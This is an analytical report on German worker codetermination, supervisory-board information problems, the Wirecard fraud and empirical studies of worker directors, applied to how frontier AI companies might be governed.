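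"Withhold" is the institute's word, and its count includes companies that chose a legal form for other reasons and lost worker seats as a side effect. The count also combines legal avoidance with lawbreaking. In the 2022 data, 172 companies unlawfully ignored the parity law, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung und -ignorierung nimmt rapide zu*. According to the foundation's newsletter, Böckler Impuls (2026), a lack of effective penalties is to blame. Family businesses made up 60% of the companies that broke the law and 66% of those that avoided it legally (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 2024). In *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung nicht verschärfen* (2024), the family-business lobby Stiftung Familienunternehmen und Politik asks the government not to tighten the rules for SEs.

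### The dispute over EU Inc.

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc., an optional company form with one set of rules across the EU. Sick (2026) warns in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern* that it would open another large loophole for companies that want to avoid worker directors. The European federation of industrial unions, industriAll Europe, also says companies could easily use it to get around board-level representation.

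The European Commission's *Questions and answers on EU Inc* (2026) says that companies cannot use the new form to circumvent workers' rights, and that a country's rules on board seats will continue to apply to every EU Inc. registered there. It does not address companies registered elsewhere. The law firm Littler points out that a new EU Inc. could register in a country with few requirements and operate permanently in Germany without worker directors, even if its workforce exceeded the German thresholds.

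The BDA, the German employers' confederation, defends the link to the place of registration. Its *Promoting European Entrepreneurship Instead of Creating New Labour Law Rules* (2026) argues that the link makes clear which law applies, and that every EU Inc. will still be subject to some country's rules on worker participation. It adds that existing EU protections would cover companies that convert or merge across borders. The German government has suggested also considering how many employees a company has in other countries, but the BDA says this would create uncertainty and slow down growing companies.

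A draft report in the European Parliament goes further than the German government. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the report would make workers' board rights depend on where employees work instead of where the company is registered. An EU Inc. with most of its staff in Germany could not then avoid German board rules by registering abroad.

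## Does a separate supervisory board learn enough to monitor managers?

A separate supervisory board usually knows less than the managers it monitors, and making it more independent can widen the gap. Managers control most of the information the board receives, and they have a reason to share less if they expect it to cause them trouble. German law therefore requires managers to report to the board. This helps when honest managers would otherwise forget to pass information on. It did little at Wirecard, a payments company whose supervisory board did not discover that €1.9 billion was missing until the auditor failed to find the money.

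### Why a chief executive tells a tough board less

Suppose the hospital-bed maker's chief executive wants to move production abroad. One director has run a factory in that country and could give useful advice, but after hearing the details, that director might decide the plan is bad and try to stop it. Adams and Ferreira (2005) model this dilemma mathematically in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, starting with a one-tier board that both advises and monitors the chief executive.

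1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. Independent directors find it easy to oppose the chief executive, while directors whose careers depend on the chief executive find it costly.
2. The chief executive learns which projects are realistic and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the board finds out anyway.
3. A board that knows which projects are realistic can use its own expertise to work out which is best for shareholders. Otherwise its expertise is no help. The board also decides how hard to monitor.
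4. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. If it fails, the chief executive picks, after hearing any advice the board has.

The chief executive prefers a slightly different project from the one shareholders would want, and also simply likes being in charge. A board with good information interferes more often, because it has a better idea of what to do with control. Telling the board therefore brings better advice but a higher risk of losing the decision. The chief executive tells the board if

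(V − v) + p(v − b) ≥ 0

Here V is the uncertainty about the best project without advice, and v is the uncertainty that remains after advice, so V − v is the value of the advice. The value the chief executive places on staying in control is b. The extra chance that the board takes over the decision once it has the information is p, which rises in proportion to the board's independence. The second bracket includes v because a chief executive who loses the decision to a well-informed board gets a better decision, which offsets a little of the loss of control.

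In an invented example, the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive, who loses 100 if the board takes over the decision, even after counting the value of the advice. A tough board takes over 5% of decisions when it lacks the information and 20% when it has it. Telling this board therefore brings an expected loss of 15, more than the advice is worth, so the chief executive keeps quiet. A friendlier board takes over 2% without the information and 8% with it. The expected loss from telling it is only 6, so the chief executive talks. Unless the tough board finds things out for itself, it steps in less often than the friendly one (5% against 8%) and does so without the information.

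Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is friendly enough for the chief executive to confide in. If the chief executive values control so much that only a very weak board would be told anything, shareholders may do better with a tough board that is told nothing, but only if that board has a reasonable chance of finding things out on its own. Adams and Ferreira find that when a board must get nearly all its information from the chief executive, shareholders always do best with a board the chief executive will confide in. An AI developer's outside directors may well be in this position, since they are unlikely to come across the results of an internal safety test by accident.

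In their model, Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive can withhold information without penalty. They argue that directors who spend little time at the company may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to punish anyone for withholding it.

### When two boards do better than one

In the two-tier version, Adams and Ferreira assume that the management board advises, the supervisory board monitors, and the management board passes no information to the supervisory board. The chief executive can therefore confide in the management board, which cannot take over the decision, but tells the supervisory board nothing unless losing control would hardly matter. Shareholders can make the supervisory board as tough as they like, because the chief executive would not confide in it anyway.

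A separate supervisory board often lacks the information it needs to monitor managers. If it gets that information in 40% of cases, it does on average 40% of the ideal amount of monitoring. Shareholders can make a one-tier board monitor less than the ideal so that the chief executive will share information with it. That board would do better than the supervisory board if it did 60% of the ideal amount, and worse if it did 30%. The more the chief executive values control, the less a one-tier board can monitor without losing that information, so two boards are the better choice when the chief executive values control most.

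The people who run frontier AI companies probably strongly want to keep control of training and release decisions, so on this argument their companies are good candidates for a separate board. But such a board would not know more than a one-tier board, and its only advantage would be that it was tougher on managers.

In German companies, the two boards are also less separate than in the model. Managers discuss strategy with the supervisory board and need its consent for some transactions, so the board advises them as well as monitoring them. Managers therefore again have to weigh the benefits of its advice against the drawbacks for themselves.

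Adams and Ferreira also doubt that workers belong on a supervisory board. They measure success by shareholder value, so in their model the best monitors want exactly what shareholders want. For a company with a public mission, the best monitors would be people who want what the mission requires, but the chief executive would have the same reasons to withhold information from them.

### A laboratory test with students

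*Board Structures Around the World* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2008) describes an experiment in which university students played members of different kinds of boards for small sums of money. Each board had seven members. Some were insiders, one of whom drew a colored chip from a bucket that showed them whether a project was good or bad. The others, whom the paper calls watchdogs, did not see the chip. Good and bad projects were equally likely.

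Insiders earned at least $2.70 when the board accepted a project and at most $1.80 when it rejected one, so they wanted the board to accept every project. They also risked losing $0.75 if they disagreed among themselves or the board went against them. Watchdogs could expect $2.10 from accepting a good project, $0.30 from accepting a bad one and $1.50 from a rejection. Accepting projects blindly would earn them $1.20 on average, so a watchdog who didn't trust the insiders should have rejected every project.

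On the one-tier boards, all seven members talked after the draw and then voted together. On the two-tier board, the four insiders voted first. If most of them were in favor, one insider reported the vote to the three watchdogs and answered their questions. Any two watchdogs could then block the project.

| Board | Rounds with the best decision | Bad projects that every insider voted against |
|---|---|---|
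| One tier, 4 watchdogs and 3 insiders | 93% | 28 of 33 |
| Two tiers, 3 watchdogs and 4 insiders | 80% | 19 of 34 |
| One tier, 3 watchdogs and 4 insiders | 62% | 3 of 28 |

The two-tier board stopped bad projects about as well as the one-tier board with a watchdog majority, but it did worse overall because it also rejected more good projects. Gillette and colleagues had predicted from theory that the two boards would reach the same results, so the gap probably came from how the members communicated. On the two-tier board, the watchdogs heard from only one insider, after the insiders had settled their position, so they had less chance to judge whether the other insiders agreed.

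Gillette and colleagues conclude that two-tier boards are least suited to fast-growing companies with many good investments to choose from, a description that fits frontier AI companies. But they measure the harm of wrongly rejecting or accepting a project only by the company's losses. Wrongly refusing to release a safe model loses the company some months of sales, whereas wrongly approving a dangerous one may hurt people outside the company. A board that leans towards refusal could therefore be the right one for release decisions, at least until managers and investors lose patience with it.

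The students always knew that there was a project, that it was either good or bad, and that the insiders knew which. This gave them a big advantage over a real supervisory board, which may not know that there is anything to ask about.

### What French companies chose

French law has let companies choose between one board and two since 1966. *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards* (Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues, 2014) examined which companies chose each structure. Companies where outsiders know the least relative to insiders tended to have one board, while those where insiders have the most opportunity to enrich themselves at the company's expense tended to have two. Both patterns broadly fit the theory of friendly boards. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, found that companies already monitored well by markets and institutions were less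 likely to have two boards, perhaps because they had less need for a monitoring board.

An AI developer would fit both descriptions, since its managers know far more than outsiders do and have a great deal of private power to protect. The French pattern therefore doesn't show which board structure a developer should have.

Belot and colleagues also found that a chief executive's departure depended more closely on performance at companies with two boards, which they take as a sign of stronger monitoring. But Nguyen (2011), in *Ownership Structure and Board Characteristics as Determinants of CEO Turnover*, found that French listed companies with two boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Because the companies chose their own board structure, other differences between them could explain either result.

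Even the more favorable finding is weak evidence that supervisory boards learn enough from inside the company. A listed company's profit and share price are public, so a board can dismiss a chief executive for bad results without any inside information. To act on a failed safety test, it would have to learn of the failure from inside the company.

Later research hasn't settled which board model works better. *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* (Gelter and Siems, 2026) reviews the comparisons made so far. Jungmann (2006) found no significant difference in financial performance between German two-tier and British one-tier companies. Sayari and Marcum (2022) found that European companies with one-tier boards had higher market values relative to their assets. Fard and Chung (2024) found that one-tier boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and raise the chief executive's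 pay. In their own earlier work, Gelter and Siems matched similar companies with different board types and found few significant differences in measures such as revenue, cash and debt.

Gelter and Siems's new data cover 147,000 companies in 14 European countries. A company's choice between a one-tier and a two-tier board is associated with its owners, its directors and its type of business, although the data can't show what caused the choice. Gelter and Siems also point to studies suggesting that some companies use a two-tier board to reduce the influence of women or employee representatives, because a supervisory board is further from management decisions. An AI company could likewise limit its critics' influence by giving them seats on a supervisory board that hears about decisions late.

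### The reports German managers must give

Supervisory board members get most of their knowledge from the management board's reports, as FAU's slides explain. Under § 90 of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), managers must report without waiting for a request on

- business policy and planning, at least once a year, including where and why the company has missed earlier targets;
- profitability, at the meeting that deals with the annual accounts;
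- sales and the state of the company, at least every quarter; and
- transactions that could matter greatly for profitability or liquidity, early enough for the board to give its view.

Reports should normally arrive in writing two weeks before the meeting, according to *Rechte und Pflichten*, a German guide for supervisory board members.

Most of this list is about money. If the bed maker's engineers found that a side rail could trap a patient's arm, the defect might not appear in a scheduled report until it had begun to hurt sales. Managers must also tell the chair about other important events, and the chair must inform the other members no later than the next meeting. But managers would first have to decide that the defect was important, as an AI developer's managers would with a worrying test result.

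The board, or any single member, can also ask managers for a report on the company's affairs at any time, whereas inspecting the books takes a board decision. Managers send the report to the whole board, and every member is entitled to read it. This stops managers from briefing only the members they favor, but it also prevents a member from asking an awkward question discreetly.

If managers don't report to the supervisory board, a court can impose fines of up to €5,000 at a time to make them comply. That is not much of a threat to the head of a large company. Dismissal for breach of duty is a more serious one, but the board first has to notice that information is missing.

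The best remedy for this is to decide in advance what managers must always report, so that the supervisory board can treat a missing report as a warning. The board can set detailed reporting rules, which at an AI developer could require the full results of every test for dangerous capabilities, whether or not the managers think the results matter.

### Secrecy and separate meetings

§ 116 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires members of a supervisory board to keep its confidential reports and discussions secret. A 2002 reform bill proposed adding the sentence that states this duty explicitly. A member of a listed company's board who reveals a company secret without authority can go to prison for up to two years.

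There is a good reason for this secrecy. Managers will say more to people who won't repeat it, just as they will say more to a friendly board. But secrecy makes it harder to check what managers say. Suppose a report states that the bed maker's new welding process passed all its tests. A worker director can ask the welders in general terms how the process is going, and may learn a lot from the answer. But the director could be committing a crime by showing them the report and asking whether it is true.

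Worker directors and shareholder representatives often meet separately to prepare for board meetings. Earlier editions of Germany's corporate governance code, a set of recommendations for listed companies, provided for these separate meetings and allowed managers to attend. In them, a worker director can admit to not understanding the accounts, and each group can agree on its questions. But managers may tell each group a slightly different story. And if the main discussion takes place beforehand, the two groups may just present prepared positions at the joint meeting and vote, with little chance for what one group knows to change the other's mind.

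### What worker directors might know

Worker directors give the supervisory board a way to learn things without going through the chief executive. In the model, if they raised the share of cases in which the board learns what it needs from 40% to 60%, average monitoring would rise by half. Adams and Ferreira do not consider this benefit when they question worker seats.

Worker directors can inform a supervisory board better on some subjects than on others. Many also sit on works councils, where they hear complaints from all over the company. They may know that a plant has cut its safety checks, or that product testers had two days for a job that usually takes two weeks. Managers could easily leave such facts out of a report, sometimes without meaning to mislead anyone. Worker directors are much less likely to know what is in a foreign bank account.

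Worker representatives hear only what colleagues are willing to tell them, and the colleagues who know most may work in another country. Staff at a foreign subsidiary can't vote for the worker seats and may not know who holds them. At Wirecard, some of the first people to suspect fraud worked in Singapore.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments and joined the DAX in 2018. It said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no license, and that a trustee held large sums from this business in accounts. Three partners accounted for most of its operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG's Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*.

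As early as 2008, the head of a German shareholder association alleged irregularities in Wirecard's balance sheet, according to the Financial Times' timeline of the case, *Wirecard* (2020). The audit firm EY carried out a special audit and the next year became the company's regular auditor. In 2018 in-house lawyers in Singapore began investigating colleagues they suspected of faking transactions. One of the lawyers, Pav Gill, later left and passed documents to journalists, and the Financial Times published the allegations in January 2019.

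Wirecard's supervisory board was badly equipped to investigate any of this. It had no worker directors and, until early 2019, no committees. The law did not then require an audit committee, although the governance code recommended one. The board's information about the partner business came from the managers, who said the money was real, and from accounts approved by EY, which recorded it as real.

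In October 2019 the Financial Times reported that one of Wirecard's partners had processed billions of euros in the names of customers that no longer existed or denied ever dealing with that partner. Wirecard's two boards then hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. Wirecard announced that KPMG would answer only to the supervisory board and have unrestricted access to information throughout the group. Thomas Eichelmann, the head of the new audit committee and a former finance chief of the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, supported the investigation on Wirecard's side. In January 2020 he also became chair of the supervisory board.

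KPMG reviewed the minutes of both boards, earlier audit reports and the whistleblowing system, and spoke to EY. On April 22, 2020, Wirecard told investors that the investigation had found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the balance sheet. But when the report came out six days later, KPMG could not say whether the revenue from the three partners was real. Wirecard had not supplied enough documents to answer all the allegations, according to Reuters' *The rise and fall of Wirecard* (2020).

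By then the supervisory board had used about the strongest tool such a board has, an outside investigator who reported only to it, and after six months it still didn't have an answer. That alone should have been alarming, because an honest company can normally prove where its money is. The supervisory board reorganised the management board and hired a new head of compliance, but it kept the chief executive, Markus Braun.

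On June 18, EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts. *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing* (Thomson, 2020) reported that EY had been unable to find about €1.9 billion in cash. All four managers were already under investigation. They filed a legal complaint against "unknown persons" and said Wirecard might be the victim of a huge fraud, according to *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020). The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said Wirecard was not a customer. Braun resigned on June 19, and on June 22 the company admitted the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. A Munich court has since declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated the company's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether the bank confirmations were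 forgeries.

The supervisory board already had plenty of reports, so no reporting duty would have solved this problem. An answer from banks that the managers did not control exposed the hole in the accounts. An AI developer's overseers could likewise have outside testers run a model instead of relying on the company's summary of its own tests.

Wirecard's two-tier structure is harder to blame, since Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had a one-tier board made up mostly of outsiders. A worker director might have given the lawyers in Singapore someone other than a manager to call, but the lawyers would have had to risk their jobs by trusting a stranger in Munich.

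### The 2021 reform

Germany responded to Wirecard with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, or FISG, which took effect in July 2021. Listed companies, banks and insurers must now have an audit committee, and their supervisory boards need one expert in accounting and another in auditing. When the auditor attends a meeting as an expert, managers normally may not attend.

Section 107 now lets any member of the audit committee get answers directly from the heads of the central departments that deal with the committee's subjects, such as accounting, internal audit and risk management. Previously, many lawyers thought that a supervisory board could bypass the managers and question employees only in exceptional cases, such as a strong suspicion of wrongdoing.

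The new right has conditions. An audit committee member must ask through the committee's chair, who must share the answer with the whole committee. The management board must hear about the inquiry immediately, so a head of internal audit who gives an unwelcome answer will soon have to face the managers. Supervisory board members who are not on the audit committee don't have the right.

Little is known about what the reform has achieved, partly because companies do not have to publish how often committee members use it. It would probably help most early in a problem, when a department head has doubts that are not in the managers' report. It would help much less if the department head were involved in fraud. At Wirecard, even KPMG could not get the documents it wanted, although it had been promised full access.

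An AI developer that copied the rule would have to extend it, because a committee that deals with accounts and financial risk has no obvious reason to question the people who test models. Its supervisory board would need the right to question the head of safety testing, much as a bank's can already speak to the head of risk. The board would also need to decide whether executives must be told about every conversation. If they must, the head of safety testing would know that anything said to the board could get back to the people who want the model released.

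## What do worker directors change in a company?

Giving workers up to a third of a board's seats changes wages, investment and profit very little, and probably makes jobs slightly more secure. Economists know much less about boards on which workers hold half the seats. None of their studies tested whether worker directors prevent disasters or stop dangerous products.

### The prediction that workers would drain the company

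Jensen and Meckling warned in 1979 that investors would abandon companies with worker control. They expected workers to begin "eating it up" by turning the company's assets into pay and benefits for themselves. They predicted that the country's stock of capital would shrink and that workers would end up poorer too.

Economists call the main mechanism the hold-up problem. Suppose the hospital-bed maker is considering a machine that costs €10 million. The machine would bring in €12 million after normal wages, for a gain of €2 million, but the company could resell it for only €4 million. Once the company has bought the machine, it earns nothing unless the workers run it, so they can bargain over the €8 million difference between its earnings and its resale price.

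If the workers can claim 20% of that gap, they get €1.6 million in extra pay, and the company keeps €10.4 million, more than it paid for the machine. If board seats raise the workers' share to 40%, they get €3.2 million, and the company keeps €8.8 million, less than it paid. Managers who expect this don't buy the machine, so the workers get no extra pay.

The theory therefore predicts that worker directors will raise workers' share of a company's earnings and reduce its investment. An AI developer's training runs would be especially exposed to hold-up, because nobody can resell computing time after using it.

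### Companies founded on either side of August 10, 1994

The effects of worker directors are hard to measure by comparing companies with and without them, because the law mostly gives seats to workers in large companies, which differ from small ones in many other ways. A 1994 change in German law allows a better test. Until then, nearly all stock corporations of any size had to give workers a third of the supervisory board. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, while the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed on a compromise under which existing corporations would keep their worker directors, and those incorporated from August 10 would not need any unless they grew past 500 employees. Owners had little time to react, and an old corporation cannot escape the rule by re-registering as a new one.

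In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after, using social security records to follow wages up to 2014. They also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check whether companies founded slightly earlier differed for reasons other than the reform. The reform clearly changed who sat on boards. In listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats in the older group and 3.0% in the younger group.

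Pay hardly differed. Adjusted for the kinds of workers each company employed, the estimated effect of worker directors was a 1.0% rise in pay (95% confidence interval −1.9% to 3.9%). American workers in unions typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers outside them, so worker directors do not seem to affect pay the way American unions do. They also didn't get workers a larger share of their company's success. In the younger corporations, 10% more output per worker went with about 0.7% more pay, and the figure for the older ones was nearly the same.

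Investment was, if anything, higher in the older corporations, contrary to the prediction. Their fixed assets per worker, which include buildings, machines and patents, were between 56% and 80% higher, depending on the method. These estimates are very imprecise and the true difference could be close to zero, but a large fall in investment is unlikely. Output per worker was 2% to 8% higher in the main comparisons, but with standard errors of 11 to 12 percentage points, the true effect could be a considerable loss or a considerable gain. About half the corporations in each group still existed after 20 years. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on profitability either, although they had no data on dividends or share values.

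Worker directors might favor investment because they care about the company's long-term future. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, said they aimed to secure that future and resisted shareholders' short-term interests. A less flattering possibility is that managers like running a bigger company, workers like the jobs it brings, and together they spend money that shareholders would rather have as dividends. Under either explanation, worker directors at an AI developer might well support a new data center and a faster schedule, and there is no evidence here that they would slow the company down.

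The companies in this study were also very unlike a frontier AI company. Fewer than 7% of the younger corporations had more than 500 employees, and Jäger and colleagues left out scientific research companies because the law exempts them from having worker directors.

### Finland, Norway and France

In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, but let each company and its workers negotiate the form. If they could not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a body that the company chose. Their representatives had no say over who managed the company or what managers earned. Most often they got a place on the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote. Finland is therefore a good test of what happens when workers get information and a hearing but hardly any power.

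*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with those that had 50 to 149. After the law, output per worker rose about 7% more in the larger companies. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other nonemployment fell by about two percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, with unemployment rising from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so the effect on job losses may be smaller in normal times. Voluntary departures hardly changed, which counts against the theory that workers who can complain are less likely to quit.

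The productivity result deserves some caution. Harju and colleagues tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall in job losses was still clearly significant, but they do not list productivity among the effects that remained significant.

The closest measure of safety in these studies is the Finnish data on sick leave of more than ten working days, which covers serious accidents as well as illness. About 8% of workers over 40 took such leave each year. Worker representation changed that share by roughly 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because worker representatives have more reason to prevent injuries to colleagues than harm to strangers.

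In Norway, workers can claim board seats in companies with at least 30 employees. Companies with worker directors pay more, but Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that this is because they tend to be larger and more unionized, not because of the seats. Comparing AI companies with and without staff on their boards would have the same problem, because a company that volunteers seats to its staff probably also treats them differently in other ways.

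French employers and unions are often hostile to each other, which makes France a useful check on the results from Germany and the Nordic countries. A law of August 2015 lowered the threshold for worker directors from 5,000 to 1,000 employees in France. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compares companies just above the new threshold with companies just below it, before and after the change. An older law makes collective dismissals more burdensome above the same threshold, but it applied in both periods, so the comparison should cancel out its effect.

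Mina and colleagues found no clear effect on wages and no sign of harm to productivity or profit margins. The share of staff on fixed-term contracts, about 5% before the reform, fell by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points in most comparisons. In some comparisons, fewer people also left their jobs, mainly in manufacturing and related industries. Companies had until 2017 to appoint the new directors, and the data end in 2019, so the study covers only the directors' first few years.

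Better job security might matter for safety at an AI company, because an engineer on a permanent contract risks less by reporting a failed test than one whose contract ends soon. But none of these researchers checked whether people with more secure jobs reported more problems.

Studies within one country can miss effects that spread to every company, for example if companies without worker directors raise pay to keep up with those that have them. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger and colleagues therefore examined ten reforms in a sample of 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, they combined data from other countries into an artificial comparison country with similar growth, wages and investment before the reform, and followed both for ten years. They found no clear change in wage growth, productivity growth, investment or workers' share of national income,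 and strikes did not become less common.

This evidence is fairly weak. There were only ten reforms, and four of them concerned rights on the shop floor instead of board seats. The reforms also often came during crises, together with other new laws. And worker directors would need to have a huge effect on companies for it to show up in a country's growth figures.

### When workers hold half the seats

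Older research on parity is less reassuring for shareholders. Gorton and Schmid (2004) compared German companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold for parity and found that the stock market valued the companies above it much less. Fauver and Fuerst (2006), however, found that companies with a modest number of worker directors tended to have higher share values, especially if their work needed a lot of coordination. They attributed this to the first-hand knowledge of operations that worker directors bring to the board.

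Jäger and colleagues question Gorton and Schmid's result because, if crossing the threshold were so bad for shareholders, many companies should stop hiring just before they reach 2,000 employees. Several studies have looked for a cluster of companies just below that size and found none. However, a company that becomes an SE before reaching the threshold can keep hiring without parity, which weakens the objection because such a company would not appear in the cluster.

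Gorton and Schmid's evidence on share values conflicts with that of Baums and Frick (1998), who found no effect on share prices when courts ruled on codetermination in individual companies. So it remains unclear whether parity lowers share values.

Even if worker directors lower a company's value to shareholders, the company may not be creating less value overall, because some of it may be going to workers. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) found that workers in German parity companies were better protected from layoffs and earned slightly less in return, as if paying for insurance. Suppose a hospital-bed maker's orders collapse. The company keeps 100 welders it would otherwise have dismissed, and its shareholders bear the loss. In normal years, the welders accept slightly lower pay in exchange.

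Such a deal requires the welders to trust that the company will keep its promise when orders fall. If managers ask for a pay cut to save jobs, the welders also need to know whether the crisis is real. A worker director who sees the accounts can tell them whether the company is in trouble without revealing the figures. Gregorič and Rapp (2019) also found evidence that worker directors reduce dismissals in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where workers hold only a minority of the seats, so this kind of risk sharing may not require workers to hold half the seats.

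The evidence on how parity affects pay is mixed. Svejnar (1981) found that wages in coal and steel rose about 6% after the 1951 law gave workers there full parity, but Kim and colleagues found slightly lower pay under quasi-parity.

Giving workers half the board seats might have different effects from giving them a third. Workers with a third of the seats already see the board's reports and can tell it what they know, so raising their share to half adds little information but a lot of power. If shareholders benefit from what worker directors know but lose from what they can block, the first few seats will help shareholders and later ones will hurt them. German executives' opinions fit this pattern. In one survey, 71% of them opposed abolishing minority representation, but executives generally think less well of equal representation.

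The difference could also come from the companies studied. Studies of the 1994 reform compare workers holding a third of board seats with workers holding none, in mostly small, unlisted companies. The parity studies compare half the seats with a third, in large listed companies.

The reassuring economic results come from boards on which workers could not block decisions by themselves. Staff with enough seats to block a model release would have the kind of power that may have made parity unpopular with investors. Studies of one-third representation cannot show how that power would affect a company's ability to raise money, which is the most important gap in the economic evidence for an AI company.

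Research published by the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung is more favorable to codetermination. Rapp and colleagues (2019) found higher investment at listed companies with worker directors, and in 2026 the foundation reported that codetermined companies were more successful at digital transformation. The foundation has an interest in such results, though that doesn't make them wrong. A bigger problem is that both studies relied on matching companies with similar measured characteristics. Good managers might both get on well with worker directors and introduce new technology successfully, and matching cannot rule this out unless researchers can measure management quality.

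### Why the effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, offer three explanations for the small effects. The simplest is that worker directors have little power. Shareholders can almost always outvote them, and managers often settle big decisions before worker directors hear about them. Fewer than 5% of the Finnish representatives whom Harju and colleagues surveyed thought they could influence strategy, and one said that "everything comes already decided". Swedish managing directors described worker directors as inactive in discussions of strategy but active in discussions of working conditions.

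If this explanation is right, a few worker seats are unlikely to make AI releases safer, because releasing a model is a strategic decision. Worker directors may be effective at improving working conditions, such as those on the night shift, without having any influence on what the company sells.

Jäger and Schoefer also suggest that many European workers already have a say without board seats. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers in workplaces without formal representatives said that workers had taken part in the most important recent decision. Where there were representatives, 60% of managers said the representatives had taken part. Managers may overstate how much they listen. AI researchers who are hard to replace may also have a lot of informal influence, but executives can stop listening to them at any time, whereas a board seat comes with a vote and a right to information.

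The third explanation is that unions, industry-wide pay agreements and employment law already do much of what worker directors might otherwise do. If so, board seats should raise pay more in industries where fewer workers have a collective agreement. Jäger and colleagues tested this in Germany by comparing the half of their industries with lower coverage (about 43% on average) with the other half (about 80%). They found no larger effect where coverage was low, so this explanation doesn't seem to work well, at least for wages.

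Worker directors may still matter in the United States, where few private-sector workers belong to a union and most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. They might achieve more there than in Europe because most workers have no other representation. They might also achieve less without the support of unions, which in Europe find candidates, train them and back them in disputes with management. An American AI company would have to provide this support some other way.

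### What nobody measured

Jäger and Schoefer list innovation and financial performance, but not safety, among the open questions. These studies could not have measured most of what matters about a dangerous technology.

It is hard to measure whether worker directors prevent rare disasters, because so few occur. Suppose one in a thousand companies without worker directors has a catastrophic accident each year, and worker directors halve that risk. Over ten years, a researcher would expect about five accidents among 500 companies without worker directors and about two or three among 500 companies with them. Chance could easily produce such a difference, or hide it. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so researchers can't wait for enough accidents to compare.

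These researchers used wage records and company accounts, which mostly don't show harm to outsiders. If a factory poisons a river, for example, the damage doesn't appear in its accounts until the company has to pay for it. Studies of accounting, tax and social responsibility come a little closer to measuring how a company treats the public.

No one recorded whether worker directors had ever stopped a product. Doing so would have counted against them, because a cancelled product shows up in a company's accounts as lower sales. The studies found no general loss of sales or profit, which suggests that worker directors with a minority of seats do not often force their companies to make expensive sacrifices. They might still do so once in twenty years, when it mattered most. To find out, a researcher would need board minutes showing who objected to which product and what the board did next, but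 companies keep those minutes secret.

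## Do worker directors act as watchdogs, or are they captured?

Worker directors seem to make companies' accounts more reliable, but they are less strict when strictness would lead to job losses. Managers can also win them over. For about ten years Volkswagen secretly paid the leader of its works council, who also sat on its supervisory board. Later, ten worker directors sat on that board throughout an emissions fraud that helped the company grow.

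### Checking the accounts

Managers have some choice about which year to record a sale or a cost in. If the hospital-bed maker records a sale in December but delivers the beds in March, this year's profit looks better and next year's looks worse. Such choices affect a company's accruals, which are the difference between its profit and its cash flow. Researchers estimate the normal level of accruals for a similar company and treat anything beyond that as a sign that managers may have inflated the results.

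In *The Sheep Watching the Shepherd*, Overland and Samani (2021) applied this method to companies listed in Stockholm between 2006 and 2014. Companies with worker directors had smaller abnormal accruals and made fewer excessive cuts to research spending. They also understated their profits less during the 2010–2011 round of wage bargaining, when managers had a reason to make the company look poor. The effect seemed larger when the worker directors had white-collar jobs, owned shares in the company or had served for a shorter time. The finding on length of service would fit with capture, since long-serving directors have had more time to get comfortable with management.

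Swedish workers choose whether to take up their board seats, and in more than half of the observations they had not. Overland and Samani adjusted for this, but companies whose unions claim seats may differ from the rest in ways that no adjustment can account for.

Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring or payroll maximization*, looked for cases in which good monitoring would hurt workers. They compared listed German companies above and below 500 domestic employees, the threshold at which workers get a third of the board seats. All the companies had fewer than 1,000 domestic employees. The accounting tests used 978 yearly observations from 214 companies, and the tax tests used 670 from 203, all from 2009 to 2015.

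A good monitor restrains managers who take too many risks and encourages those who take too few, so its effects can cancel out in an average. Gleason and colleagues therefore used quantile regression, which estimates the effect separately at different levels of risk-taking, from the most cautious companies to the most aggressive.

| What managers can do | What a good monitor would do | What happened with worker directors |
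|---|---|---|
| Shift profit between years | Reduce both extremes | Both extremes shrank |
| Make more goods than needed | Stop overproduction | Production was higher everywhere, even where it was already excessive |
| Cut office spending to raise profit | Stop extreme cuts, trim waste | Extreme cuts were smaller, but waste was not |
| Reduce the company's tax bill | Reduce both extremes | Both extremes shrank, less clearly where jobs could move abroad |

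Overproduction raises reported profit because it spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units, even if the extra goods sit unsold. It also gives workers more hours. Overproduction is the clearest evidence that worker directors go easy on managers when both sides gain.

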